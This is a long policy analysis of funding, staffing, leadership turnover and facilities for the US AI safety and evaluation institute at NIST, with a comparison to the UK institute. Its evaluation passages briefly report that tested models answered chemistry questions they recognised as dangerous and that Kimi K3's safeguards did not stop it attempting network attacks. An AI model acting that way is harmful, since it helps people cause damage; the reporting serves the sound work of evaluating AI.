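The committee expanded the centre's duties but did not change the $20 million. According to the House Science Committee's record of the meeting, members added work on standards for AI agents, research on explaining how AI systems reach their results, and assessments of how far AI can do AI research by itself. Obernolte withdrew his amendment to authorize $100 million a year, and Zoe Lofgren withdrew another on appropriations and loan repayment.

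The committee's chairman, Brian Babin of Texas, said he wanted a higher figure too, but he wanted to authorize the centre "in a manner that does not undermine future progress on the bill", Roll Call reported. He presumably feared that a higher figure would lose the bill votes on the House floor.

Obernolte's $100 million looks more like a round number than an estimate. He used the same figure in the draft, where the centre would run a national audit system, and in H.R. 9363, which has no audits and gives the director no regulatory or enforcement powers. He told the committee that the centre would have too many responsibilities for $20 million. He may well be right, but neither text includes a cost estimate.

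The dates in H.R. 9363 are also inconsistent. It authorizes money for six fiscal years, but the centre's legal basis would end five years after enactment. If the president signed the bill in January 2027, that legal basis would end in January 2032, more than eight months before the end of the last funded year.

There seems to have been no floor vote since June. In August, the bill-tracking site Modern Action still listed the committee vote as the latest action. If the bill has not become law when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will expire and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. The Senate would also have to pass the bill, and it has its own bill to put the centre into law, the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026).

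A small bill can sometimes pass as part of a larger one. The 2020 AI act, which all three House proposals would amend, passed in that year's defence authorization act.

### Why $20 million authorized is not $20 million

Suppose the president signed H.R. 9363 tomorrow. The Treasury would not release a dollar, and NIST could not sign a contract on the strength of it. The bill only authorizes a later law to provide the money, and that law would have to go through the usual stages:

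1. The appropriations committees decide how much each of their subcommittees may spend. The Senate committee's total for the FY2027 CJS bill is $81.1 billion, and a new authorization would not raise it.
2. The CJS subcommittees divide their totals among agencies. The House committee's figure for NIST's own research in FY2027 is $725.4 million.
3. Within that figure, appropriators decide what the institute may have. Going from the House committee's $15 million to the authorized $20 million would mean taking $5 million from other NIST research, or from another agency.
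4. Both chambers pass a final bill. Under another stopgap, the institute would probably stay near $10 million, whatever the authorization.

Congress's budget rules don't count an authorization of this kind as spending, so no member of the Science Committee had to cut anything to support it, which also helps explain the unanimous committee vote. An appropriator who wanted to provide the same $20 million would have to take it from another program, so support among authorizers is a poor guide to what appropriators will do.

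Appropriators can also exceed an authorized sum, and they often fund programmes whose authorizations have expired. But an authorization gives opponents grounds to object to a larger sum. If the institute's supporters got H.R. 9363 enacted, a House member could object that the administration's $27 million request for FY2027 exceeded the authorized amount by $7 million, though the House could waive the objection.

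### What happened to NIST's last authorization

NIST has recently received less money than Congress authorized for it. The CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022 appropriated $52.7 billion over several years, mostly for the semiconductor industry. For NIST's laboratories, the act only authorized yearly sums and left the money to later spending bills.

The semiconductor programmes had their money from the start, but the laboratories received less than the act authorized. For FY2023, the act authorized about $979 million for their research, and Congress provided $890.5 million, a shortfall of 9 percent. For FY2024, the authorized sum rose to roughly $1.05 billion, but the appropriation fell to $857.2 million, and the shortfall doubled to 18 percent.

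The authorized sums kept rising after that, but appropriations did not. In FY2026, NIST had $843.9 million for its own research, about $135 million less than the act had authorized for the first year it covered.

Congress gave the research account $1,080.0 million in FY2024, slightly more than the authorized sum, but part of that money was for community projects. Without them, the appropriation fell short of the target.

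NIST's research budget grew in FY2023, the first year after the act, and the authorization may have helped. But the spending caps that Congress agreed on ten months after the act mattered more than its funding target.

The comparison is imperfect because $190 million for laboratories is much harder to find than $10 million for one office, and the institute has White House support that the laboratories lack. Still, the CHIPS and Science Act passed with votes from both parties and a great deal of publicity, yet within two years its research targets were out of reach. A committee vote is therefore weak evidence that H.R. 9363 would do better.

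### What a statute would add

A law could still do a good deal for the institute without providing any money.

The clearest benefit of H.R. 9363 would be that a commerce secretary could not abolish the centre by order. The bill provides that the secretary "shall establish" it in NIST within 60 days, and closing it before the law expired would require Congress to change the law. The secretary would also have to appoint a director within three months, a useful deadline for an office without a permanent leader.

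The bills protect the centre to different degrees. Lieu's bill would require NIST to set it up only "subject to the availability of appropriations", so NIST would have no duty to act if Congress provided no money. H.R. 9363 has no such condition. If it passed and appropriators added nothing, NIST would still have to run the centre and would have to pay for it by taking money from research in its other laboratories, much as it did in FY2024.

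Obernolte and Trahan's draft would require the commerce secretary to establish the centre but does not require it to be in NIST. If the secretary put it elsewhere in the department, appropriators would probably have to fund it from a different account.

H.R. 9363 would fix only part of the institute's mission in law. It would require the director to evaluate American and foreign AI systems and to offer developers voluntary testing agreements, so a secretary could not drop that work. But the director could also take any other action he or she thought necessary for the centre's broad purposes, and would help decide which AI systems the law covers. Publishing the evaluations would be optional, although members of Congress have been asking why the institute's reports stopped.

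The authorized sum would at least give appropriators a figure to debate. If H.R. 9363 became law, the institute's supporters, who named no figure in their April letter, could ask for $20 million as the amount Congress had already agreed the institute needed. The secretary would also have to report the centre's budget every year to the House Science Committee and the Senate Commerce Committee, which would help fill the gap in public figures for the institute.

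### Too permanent or too small

People who distrust new federal agencies can reasonably worry that a temporary office the executive branch set up without Congress would become a statutory body with a target budget twice its current one. Its sponsor already wants five times that. The June meeting gives the worry some support. In a single session, the committee added three areas of work, which are a good argument for more money the next year, and the chairman promised to revisit the sum.

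H.R. 9363 has some protection against this. The law would expire after five years, the director could not regulate anyone, and appropriators could go on giving the centre $10 million, or nothing. The worry applies more to the Obernolte–Trahan draft. A centre that could cover its costs from fees would no longer depend on appropriators to grow. Because the companies it oversees would pay those fees, it could become too friendly to them as easily as too large. The three-year limit would force Congress to review the arrangement, but by then the centre would have staff, licensed auditors and a steady income, which are hard to take away.

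Fixing a sum could also leave the institute too small. H.R. 9363 authorizes the same $20 million in FY2032 as in FY2027. If inflation is 3 percent a year, the FY2032 sum would buy only what about $17 million buys in FY2027, and the cost of testing AI may rise much faster than inflation. The bill lets the commerce secretary study how much the centre needs and recommend a figure to Congress, but doesn't require it.

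## Staff, computing and outside help

The institute's $10 million would pay about 28 technical employees for a year and leave almost nothing for computing. That estimate uses a cost model from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that wants Congress to give the institute far more. IFP assumes each employee earns $195,200, the top of the government's main pay scale in Washington in 2025, and multiplies that by 1.8 to get a full cost of about $350,000. The multiplier matches the ratio of internal running costs to salaries in NIST's budget papers.

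### What $10 million buys

The institute needs more than staff to do much testing, so IFP adds 10 percent to the staff bill for other overhead, then budgets 10 percent of the new total for outside contracts and grants and 8 percent for computing. Divided this way, $10 million would pay for 22 people, about $850,000 in contracts and grants, and about $680,000 of computing.

A second estimate of the headcount comes from NIST's FY2027 request, in which NIST asked for $16.1 million to cover 25 full-time salaries and the contracts, equipment and services the new staff would need. That is about $642,000 per full-time employee, and at that rate $10 million would support only 15 people.

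The table gives estimates, not reported headcounts, and rounds them down to whole people.

| Yearly funding | Staff only, at $350,000 each | With IFP's shares for overhead, contracts and computing | At NIST's $642,000 per salary |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million (current ceiling) | 28 | 22 | 15 |
| $15 million (House committee's FY2027 ceiling) | 42 | 33 | 23 |
| $27 million (FY2027 request) | 77 | 59 | 42 |

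The last column is probably too low because it counts only the 25 salaries in the first year's budget. If NIST filled all 34 planned posts with the same money, each would cost about $472,000, and $10 million would support 21 people, close to the 22 in the middle column. IFP acknowledges that its own model overstates the cost of administrators and understates the cost of senior researchers because it applies one salary to everybody.

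NIST doesn't seem to have published the institute's headcount for 2024, 2025 or 2026, so the estimate is hard to check. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported in July 2026 that the British institute had more than three times as many staff as the American one. An American staff of 22 to 28 would imply a British staff of more than 66 to 84, but the comparison is too loose to rule out an American staff of 40. NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*, last updated on 30 September 2026, describes the institute's six teams as small. With 28 people, the teams would average fewer than five members each, even if every employee belonged to one.

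Computing may be less of a constraint than staff. In July 2026, the American and British institutes tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on a simulated attack against a company network. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes ten attempts, each with a limit of 100 million tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes). The whole test could therefore use up to a billion tokens, which would cost $10,000 at an illustrative price of $10 per million. At that rate, $680,000 would pay for 68 such tests a year.

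Preparing a test and reviewing its results takes more staff time than running it. Evaluators have to find the set-up that brings out a model's full ability, then read what IFP describes as hundreds of pages of its reasoning to check whether it solved a problem properly or the question was flawed. A team of four or five can't do that for every important release.

### Pay limits and ways around them

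In 2025, AI companies commonly advertised research jobs with salaries above $300,000, not counting shares. The best-known researchers could get far more. That June, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million (enough to fund the institute for ten years), though Meta's technology chief disputed his account.

NIST has some room to pay more than $195,200. IFP suggests that it hire senior researchers and team leads into special scientific and senior-level posts, or through the "excepted service", which covers jobs outside the government's ordinary competitive hiring. But the special posts had a pay limit of $225,700 in 2025, still far below what the companies pay.

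Other arrangements bring people in temporarily:

- The National Academies run a research associateship programme with application rounds in February and August. Of the institute's six teams, only Applied Systems, which studies how people use AI in real settings, lists it as a route in.
- Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, universities, state and local governments and some non-profits can lend staff to a federal agency, usually for up to two years. The act doesn't cover AI companies.
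- Other agencies can lend employees and go on paying them.
- NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* also offers guest researcher arrangements.

IFP calls loans of staff "piecemeal" and doubts they could sustain even a small version of the institute. Borrowed experts also leave after a year or two, often just as they have learned how the agency works.

The proposed EPIC Act would create a NIST Foundation, a non-profit that could pay for fellowships with money from industry and philanthropy. The fellowships would help with recruitment, but AI companies could end up helping to pay the people who test their products. Congress would need to decide which donors the foundation could take money from, and for what purposes.

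Both funding and hiring requirements limit the institute's staffing. It hires only US citizens and expects them to work in person in Washington or San Francisco, which rules out a good part of the AI research workforce. At the end of September 2026, none of its six teams was hiring, and Congress had not provided money for the 34 extra posts.

A few strong researchers have joined the institute, evidently for less pay. Transformer wrote that the institute's technical staff were widely considered some of the best in Washington. Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, previously led work at OpenAI on making models do what their developers intend. The institute has had more trouble keeping a director than recruiting a few such researchers.

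### Directors and dismissals

Elizabeth Kelly, the first director, left in February 2025, soon after the change of president. Later that month, news reports said NIST was preparing to dismiss about 500 probationary employees, who are generally in their first year or two in a job and have weaker legal protection. The institute was barely a year old, so it was bound to have many of them. NIST seems to have dismissed several dozen people in early March, but there is no clear public count of how many of them worked at the institute.

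In April 2026, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became the institute's director. The White House removed him four days into the job. Transformer attributed his removal partly to the administration's hostility toward Anthropic.

Chris Fall took over the same month. On 20 July, the Commerce Department confirmed that he was resigning, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. The department gave no reason, according to CyberScoop, and made NIST's director, Arvind Raman, the institute's acting director as well. Raman still held both jobs in November.

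Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on 13 August to ask why the institute kept losing its leaders. He cited reports that the White House had forced out Fall as well as Burns. The department has said publicly that Fall resigned. Both accounts could be true, since officials who are forced out often resign.

This turnover probably hurts recruitment more than the pay limits do. A researcher might accept half the salary to spend two years on important work under a director with a plan. The offer is much less attractive when nobody knows who the next director will be or whether the job could end within a week because of a past employer.

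### The move toward the White House

On 12 October 2026, Reuters relayed a report by the news site The Information that the administration planned to move three of the institute's senior officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official cited coordination problems with the Commerce Department and said the institute's leaders needed to be closer to where the administration makes decisions on AI.

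ABC News published a milder version on 8 November. Two former officials said the administration had asked the institute's officials to report informally to a White House office. It isn't clear whether anyone has moved, or whether the institute still pays them. Three employees would be 11 to 14 percent of a staff of 22 to 28. At IFP's full cost per employee, they would take up about $1 million of the institute's $10 million while working for another office.

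Critics worry that the White House could change or suppress findings to suit the technology industry, and that politics could shape decisions on issues such as cybersecurity and biological weapons. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she hoped the government would leave such work to nonpartisan or bipartisan experts. Others argue that being closer to the president could give the institute more prominence and perhaps more money.

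The argument about prominence has some merit, because the institute could reasonably want to be closer to decisions on which it now has little influence. Earlier in 2026, the administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The institute seems to have tested the technology days before Anthropic took it offline, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on what the technology could do. By Transformer's account, however, the decision came out of a contest for influence among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders, and the institute's tests had little effect on it.

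The argument about money is weaker. The White House already supports a bigger budget for the institute, but Congress sets the amount. Moving three people across Washington wouldn't obviously persuade appropriators to provide more, and it might put some off if they suspect they would be paying for White House staff.

The critics have better evidence, though it also suggests that keeping the institute in the Commerce Department offers little protection. According to The Information, Lutnick invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the institute around April, about six months before the October report. The White House removed Burns that month, and the order to stop publishing certain reports followed in June. The institute's officials still worked in the Commerce Department throughout. The White House could already overrule them, so the move would mostly make that power more visible.

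### Resources outside the $10 million

The rest of NIST is the largest potential source of extra help. IFP estimates that roughly 70 percent of NIST's research account is flexible. NIST's Information Technology Laboratory also does AI work that overlaps with the institute's. In May 2026, for instance, a researcher from each presented joint work on how to respond when AI systems fail.

IFP also points to the Commerce Department's Nonrecurring Expenses Fund, which typically has tens of millions of dollars a year for one-off investments. Other federal agencies could buy evaluations from the institute under the Economy Act, which lets one agency pay another for services. Neither is a dependable way to pay permanent staff.

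The Technology Modernization Fund awarded the institute $10 million, but the institute has to pay back at least some of it. The fund's status page lists the transfer as complete and the repayment as 20 percent. If that means a fifth of the award, NIST has returned $2 million. IFP and Transformer both call the money a loan and count half of it in each of two years, which brings their FY2026 total for the institute to $15 million. NIST recorded no new transfer that year, so the extra $5 million can only be money the institute already held, and it can't count on having that much again.

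Other agencies contribute experts and, in some cases, classified knowledge that the institute lacks. They do this mainly through a taskforce called Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS). It began with members from the departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the National Institutes of Health. By May 2026 it had participants from more than ten agencies, according to NIST. Their help probably saves the institute from hiring its own specialists in subjects such as nuclear weapons, whom it could hardly afford. The institute also has an agreement with the General Services Administration to support the evaluation of AI systems that the government is considering buying.

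Private partners also provide labour. In February 2025, the institute announced a research agreement with Scale AI, a company that builds tests and supplies data for AI systems. By law, an agency can contribute staff and equipment to such an agreement but can't pay its partner, so Scale had to cover its own costs. The first result came 20 months later, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). It was DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that measures how much a model helps with work that could be either useful or dangerous.

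Scale ran about 30 advanced models on the questions. They got roughly half right, and the best model got about 67 percent. More worryingly, models often identified a question as potentially dangerous and answered it anyway. The institute would have struggled to pay for this alone, since chemistry experts had to write the questions and evaluators with doctorates had to review them.

### Depending on the companies it tests

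The institute needs AI companies' cooperation to test American models before release. It signed its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, and later signed with Google, Microsoft and xAI. A company can decline to sign, or offer less access than the institute would like. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that safety claims about AI "still rely entirely" on tests that companies run themselves or buy from firms they have chosen. This is overstated, because the American and British institutes run their own tests, but when the results stay private, the public has little evidence besides the companies' own claims.

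The institute relies on companies to share their models voluntarily, which gives it a reason to soften its findings. If it published a damaging report on a company's new model, the company could refuse to share the next one, and the institute couldn't compel it to. A larger budget wouldn't remove this incentive. There is no public evidence that the institute has softened a finding because of it.

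Chinese models that anyone can download don't pose this problem, because the institute can test them without asking permission and has no partnership to lose. Since the 2025 renaming, every evaluation of a particular model on NIST's list of publications has been of a Chinese one, with American models included only for comparison. Under the Biden administration, the institute published results from a test of an American model that it ran jointly with its British counterpart. The need for access may partly explain the change, but the Trump administration's interest in competing with China probably explains more of it.

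Working with Scale raises a different concern. The government has a test of AI models from Scale, and Meta, which develops such models, bought 49 percent of the company in 2025. Scale's policy head, Max Fenkell, told FedScoop that the government had chosen chemistry as the subject and that Scale was keeping the data private so that no model could learn the answers in advance. Those precautions are sensible, but the institute has to trust Scale to keep to them.

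OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give the institute more money and support, ABC News reported. The company may sincerely want a competent government tester, or it may prefer voluntary testing to regulation.

### Seventeen duties and a halt in publishing

The AI Action Plan of July 2025 gave the institute 17 tasks. They include measuring what AI can do, testing it for national security risks, writing voluntary standards, coordinating other agencies and analysing global competition. The institute has 22 to 28 employees, fewer than two per task. The plan isn't legally binding, so officials can delay some tasks, and they seem to have done so.

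IFP estimates that doing all of the plan's work properly would cost $84 million a year. About $52 million of that would pay for the main teams, or almost 150 people at $350,000 each. Another $10.2 million, slightly more than the institute's entire budget line, would cover just one of the four areas of work: sharing findings, shaping international standards and working with industry. IFP's cheaper version costs $26 million and leaves out many of the secondary tasks. IFP is campaigning for a bigger institute and interpreted the plan's tasks itself, so the $84 million estimate is best read as ambitious. The $26 million estimate is more credible because the administration requested an amount within $1 million of it.

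One task progressed slowly. The plan asked NIST, including the institute, to help add AI failures to the standard procedures that organizations follow in a cyber emergency. Ten months later, *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) was still "sketching the problem space", in the words of its subtitle. By late November the institute had published key practices, but only for incidents that happen while developers are training or evaluating a model.

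In early June 2026, the administration reportedly ordered the institute to stop releasing reports on the capabilities of leading AI models, according to *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026). A month earlier, the Commerce Department had removed details of the testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI from its website without explanation.

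The order followed a change in who tests AI for cyber risks. On 2 June, President Trump had told the Treasury, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency to set up a classified process for measuring how well advanced models can carry out cyberattacks. The NSA's director would decide when to share the results with AI developers and researchers. There is a fair case for withholding some details, because a full account of how a model broke into a network could help someone repeat the attack, but that hardly justifies withholding every finding.

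Ted Budd (2026), a Republican senator from North Carolina, made a version of this argument in a letter on 26 June. He supported the NSA's role but asked the White House to let the institute publish its research "to the extent possible", because outside researchers build on it and businesses use it to avoid unsafe Chinese models. He addressed the letter to Cairncross and Kratsios and only copied it to Lutnick, who nominally oversees the institute.

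The halt was partial and temporary. On 17 July, the institute released NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which found the Chinese model about as capable overall as an OpenAI model from seven months earlier. The joint assessment of Kimi K3, released six days later, found that the model reached step 17 of a 32-step attack on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. It also found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop the model from attempting attacks. The institute later published an assessment of GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August.

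The institute published four assessments of particular models in 2026, including a May evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro. ABC News was therefore too sweeping when it reported in November that the institute had stopped publishing its research. NIST promised four reports for 2027 if it received no extra money, so that lower target looks achievable.

The institute has not published an evaluation devoted to an American model since its first renaming. It has also reportedly stopped publishing findings on whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points or censor their answers. The Action Plan specifically called for that research and for the institute to publish it "as appropriate", which leaves officials room to withhold it. Khanna asked Lutnick whether the institute would test future Chinese models for propaganda at all, and requested an answer by 1 September.

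A shortage of money doesn't explain either gap well. The institute already runs the American models it uses for comparison, and writing up results costs little once the testing is done. More staff would help it examine more models and finish its slower projects, but the administration would still decide what is published.

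## The condition of NIST's buildings

In March 2024, the month Congress first provided money for the institute, the Washington Post described leaks, mould, power cuts and unreliable internet at NIST. The agency's own documents support much of that account. Four years earlier, the head of its facilities office told NIST's outside advisers that about 58 percent of its buildings were in poor to critical condition (Vaughn 2020, *Facilities Overview*). Staff in Boulder, Colorado, were carrying hard drives from place to place because they couldn't send the files over the network.

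Bad buildings don't necessarily weaken the institute, because a leak that ruins a microscope may not hinder people who test software.

### A study of two campuses

In 2020, Congress asked NIST to hire an independent body to assess its campuses. NIST chose the National Academies, a private organization that advises the government on science. The National Academies' *Technical Assessment of the Capital Facility Needs* (2023) covers the main campus in Gaithersburg, Maryland, and the smaller one in Boulder. A committee of about a dozen specialists in fields such as construction, building management and measurement toured both sites, interviewed researchers, and reviewed NIST's plans and cost estimates.

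The committee judged the buildings' condition by an index that compares the cost of repairing a building with the cost of replacing it. A laboratory that would cost $100 million to replace and needs $15 million of repairs scores 85 percent. The Commerce Department's goal is 90 percent for research buildings and 80 percent for others, so that laboratory would miss its goal. Across the two campuses, 63 percent of research facilities and 69 percent of other facilities missed theirs.

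A laboratory that scores 89 percent fails the standard, so a failing building is not necessarily in poor condition. The index also measures only disrepair, not whether a building suits its present work. A 1960s laboratory in perfect repair may still be unable to hold its temperature steady enough for modern measurements. NIST separately estimated that 86 percent of its technical staff worked in laboratories in poor or critical condition.

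Researchers told the National Academies committee that building problems cost them between 10 and 40 percent of their productivity, and typically about 20 percent. These are the researchers' own estimates for the laboratories the committee visited, so they are a weak basis for a figure covering all of NIST. The damage to equipment is better evidence:

- In Boulder, a leaking roof soaked an electron microscope. NIST repaired it, but hidden corrosion later started a fire that destroyed it. A replacement would cost about $2.5 million.
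- In Gaithersburg, a corroded pipe fitting failed in a building that dates only from 2004, and the flood ruined instruments worth $5.2 million.
- Also in Gaithersburg, a burst water main from the 1960s damaged the room around a device that had helped scientists to redefine the kilogram. After more than a year of repairs, its measurements were only half as precise as before.

The first two incidents together cost about three-quarters of what the institute may receive in a year. Boulder also had 20 power cuts or surges between August 2019 and April 2020. NIST estimated that these cost $9 million and that researchers lost 47,000 hours of work. Those hours equal about 23 people working for a year, roughly the staff that $10 million would support at the institute.

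### The recommended sum

The committee recommended spending $300 million to $400 million a year for at least 12 years to renovate and replace buildings. It also endorsed, with conditions, NIST's plan to spend another $120 million to $150 million a year on maintenance and repairs. Together, the two come to between $420 million and $550 million a year in 2022 prices, at least 42 times the AI Safety Institute's budget line.

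These amounts are essentially NIST's own estimates. The facilities office that would spend the money commissioned the study, and the committee reviewed the office's cost figures only at a high level. The committee didn't rank the buildings itself or examine other approaches, partly because it thought more studies and alternatives would delay the repairs.

The committee's diagnosis is therefore more convincing than its proposed spending. NIST's outside advisers had warned about the buildings every year since 2002, and the committee traced the decay to more than 20 years of underfunding. But NIST had proposed a cheaper plan in 2020, with 11 major projects for $2.03 billion over 26 years. The newer plan has 30 projects for $5.1 billion over 12 years. Congress could reasonably prefer the slower plan, though some researchers would then wait until the 2040s for a usable laboratory.

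### Why the construction account misleads

Two parts of NIST's construction account fund work on the agency's own sites. One pays for major projects, such as rebuilding a laboratory, and the other pays for safety work, maintenance and repairs. Day-to-day running costs, such as cleaning, come mainly from an internal charge on NIST's spending. The charge applies to research money, so part of the institute's $10 million presumably goes toward running the campuses. The National Academies committee found that NIST also charges its construction money, at a rate that rose from 1 percent in 2012 to 4.5 percent in FY2021. At that rate, $5.8 million of the FY2026 construction money would go to overhead.

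Congress also uses the account to fund community projects, such as university laboratories. The account grew to $206 million in FY2022, but $126 million of that went to seven outside projects. NIST's own facilities got $80 million, the same as the year before.

The table separates the two and compares NIST's own money with $420 million, the low end of the study's recommendation. The FY2023 and FY2024 figures come from Szakal's June 2024 slides.

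| Millions of dollars | NIST's own facilities | Community projects | Account total | NIST's own money as a share of $420 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FY2023 | 130.0 | 332.3 | 462.3 | 31% |
| FY2024 | 87.8 | 80.2 | 168.0 | 21% |
| FY2025 | 87.8 | 0 | 87.8 | 21% |
| FY2026 | 128.0 | 257.9 | 385.9 | 30% |
| FY2027 request | 87.8 | 0 | 87.8 | 21% |
| FY2027 House committee | 87.8 | 0 | 87.8 | 21% |

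In FY2023, the account's total was higher than the study's minimum, but less than a third of it was for NIST's own buildings. Over the four years from FY2023 to FY2026, NIST received $433.6 million for its own facilities, barely more than the study's minimum for a single year.

### Up and down since 2023

The act that cut NIST's research funding in FY2024 also cut funding for the agency's own facilities by $42.2 million, or almost a third. Recurring costs took $54.6 million of the remainder, leaving about $33 million for repairs. NIST put its repair backlog at more than $1 billion.

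For FY2025, the Biden administration requested $311.5 million, about three-quarters of the study's minimum. More than half, $178.3 million, was to modernize one building, the radiation physics laboratory, whose work underpins the accuracy of mammograms. The other $133.2 million was for maintenance and repairs, an amount within the range the study endorsed. Congress instead passed a full-year stopgap that kept funding at $87.8 million.

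The FY2026 act raised NIST's facilities funding by $40 million, to $128.0 million, which Democrats on the Senate Appropriations Committee said would help to repair and upgrade major research facilities. Routine maintenance takes about $53 million before NIST can start on the backlog, so the increase more than doubled the money for backlog repairs, from $34 million to $75 million. *NIST Facilities and Boulder Campus Wildfire Preparedness* (Vanek 2026) divides the $75 million into $48 million for the highest-risk projects and $27 million for the plants that heat and cool the campuses.

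For FY2027, both the president and the House committee would go back to $87.8 million and undo that gain. NIST has a list of urgent repairs that would cost $678 million. At $75 million a year it would finish them in about nine years, and at $34 million in about 20, assuming that prices stay the same and nothing else breaks. (The list covers only a first wave of projects, so the backlog hasn't necessarily shrunk since 2023.)

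Vanek described the FY2026 maintenance money as "aligned" with the study because $128 million is within the study's range of $120 million to $150 million. That is generous, since the range is in 2022 prices and the committee warned that it might be far too low and suggested starting at $150 million. Vanek was franker about major renovations, for which NIST last received money in 2018. Vaughn's 2020 slides mention an FY2020 appropriation for a renovation in Boulder, so the last such money may have come slightly later. Either way, Congress has provided nothing for major renovations, the larger part of the study's recommendation, since the study came out.

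The Senate committee's summary gives no figure for construction. The House subcommittee's text would require the Commerce Department to give Congress a cost estimate for every NIST construction project above $5 million, including its needs for the following five years. These estimates would give appropriators a clearer idea of the work they were postponing.

### What an institute that tests software needs

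Most of the problems with NIST's laboratories wouldn't affect AI testing. They affect researchers who measure mass or make quantum devices, who need steady temperatures, the right humidity, clean air and floors that don't vibrate. In Colorado, dry winter air destroyed radiation sensors, and NIST delivered sensors to two national laboratories months late as a result.

The institute's staff also seem to work mostly in its San Francisco and Washington offices, away from NIST's two campuses. Some may use the Gaithersburg campus, which is close to Washington, but the typical employee probably doesn't work under a leaking ceiling.

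The institute needs reliable electricity. Some of the original electrical equipment in Gaithersburg is so unsafe that NIST has to cut the power to a building before anyone can service the equipment. According to the National Academies committee, yearly maintenance shutdowns stopped work for a month at a time. They halted all of NIST's testing of face recognition software, which is close to the institute's own work, and delayed results that police forces use. Replacing the electrical system in the first of these buildings cost $7 million.

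A decaying building can stop NIST from testing software, most likely when the computers are in that building. If the institute rents computing from a commercial provider, or tests a model on its developer's servers, a power cut at NIST would inconvenience the staff but would not shut down the model.

A slow network could be a bigger nuisance. The files for a large open model can be hundreds of gigabytes, and staff who had to move them across a campus like the one Vaughn described might also end up carrying hard drives. In 2018, NIST estimated that its networks needed $40 million of upgrades, and it made the facilities office responsible for them without giving it more money. The office now has to fund network cables from the same budget as roofs and steam pipes. The FY2025 request included network upgrades, but Congress didn't provide the increase. The effect on the institute depends on whether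 its offices use the old networks, which NIST doesn't seem to have said publicly.

Secure rooms are harder to do without, because some of the institute's partner agencies hold classified material, which people can handle only in rooms approved for it. A shortage of such rooms could limit who takes part in a test and how quickly they see the results. There is no public evidence of a shortage, though, and the institute could borrow space from a partner agency. Other agencies now run the classified testing of AI's hacking ability, which may also reduce the institute's need for its own rooms.

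More computing wouldn't necessarily require a new building. NIST ranks a combined data centre and parking garage in Gaithersburg eighth on its list of building priorities, so the institute would wait a long time for it. Renting would be quicker.

### The case that decay holds back AI testing

People who want more money for NIST's AI work have often pointed to the condition of its buildings, as the 2024 coalition did in its letter to appropriators. They were right about NIST's laboratories, but there is no public evidence that a leak, power cut or network failure has delayed any of the institute's tests. The study contains no such evidence because its committee gathered its material in 2022, before the institute existed. The AI increase that the coalition supported was for the research account, so it wouldn't have paid for roof repairs.

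The condition of NIST's buildings could affect the institute through recruitment. AIP reported that a later review panel found decaying facilities made it harder for NIST's physics laboratory to hire, especially the strongest candidates. Vaughn also worried about NIST's reputation. In Physics Today's *Urgent measures are needed to shore up NIST's crumbling facilities*, he said visiting scientists were amazed by the results NIST got in such buildings, and he wondered how long it would be before they started to doubt those results. An AI researcher deciding whether to join an office in San Francisco has less reason to care about either problem. Low pay and the rapid turnover of directors are more likely to deter them.

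Poor buildings could also harm the institute by affecting the colleagues it consults. NIST staff estimated that swings in temperature and humidity made research at an automated biology laboratory in Gaithersburg about four times slower than expected. Biologists with experience in such a laboratory could help the institute judge whether a model's advice on a dangerous experiment would work. They can still give that help when their laboratory is in poor condition, so the institute would be harmed only slowly, if they left or fell behind in their field.

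The best-supported link between the condition of NIST's buildings and the institute is financial. Laboratories have used their research budgets to buy backup generators and other protection against power cuts, and those budgets come from the same account as the institute's funding of up to $10 million. If building decay wasted 1 percent of NIST's $843.9 million for research in FY2026, it would waste $8.4 million, almost as much as the institute's maximum. The administration's FY2027 plan would enlarge the institute while cutting research and construction, leaving the other laboratories with less money for their work and probably more repairs to pay for from their budgets.

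## Comparison with the United Kingdom's institute

The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute does much the same job as the US institute and has about eight times as much money. Both governments announced their institutes around the same summit in November 2023, and both institutes test advanced AI models with the developers' consent. No law establishes either institute, so the lack of a statute can't explain the difference in funding.

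### British funding since 2023

The British government committed funding before it created its institute. In April 2023, Rishi Sunak's government set up a task force on advanced AI, modelled on the country's COVID-19 vaccine unit, and committed £100 million to it. Sunak turned the task force into the AI Safety Institute that November. In the government's announcement, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, he also promised to invest in safe AI development for the rest of the decade. The institute has been called the AI Security Institute since February 2025.

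The £100 million was start-up money meant to last for more than a year. TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) called it around 10 times the American institute's budget, but the American figure of $10 million was for a single year. If the UK fund covered the two financial years to March 2025, the UK institute had £50 million a year, and the ratio of annual budgets was closer to six.

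Yearly figures are available from 2025/26 (the British financial year runs from April to March). The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2025), which then housed the UK institute, allotted it £66 million for 2025/26 and £60 million for each of the next four years. The four-year total of £240 million comes from the government's June 2025 Spending Review. It was part of £2 billion to implement a national AI plan, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*.

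Under that settlement, the yearly sum fell by 9 percent and then stayed flat until 2030, while DSIT's overall research budget was due to grow faster than inflation. In a footnote, DSIT described the money as enough "to maintain current operations". Like the US institute, the UK institute was not funded to grow, but its budget was much larger.

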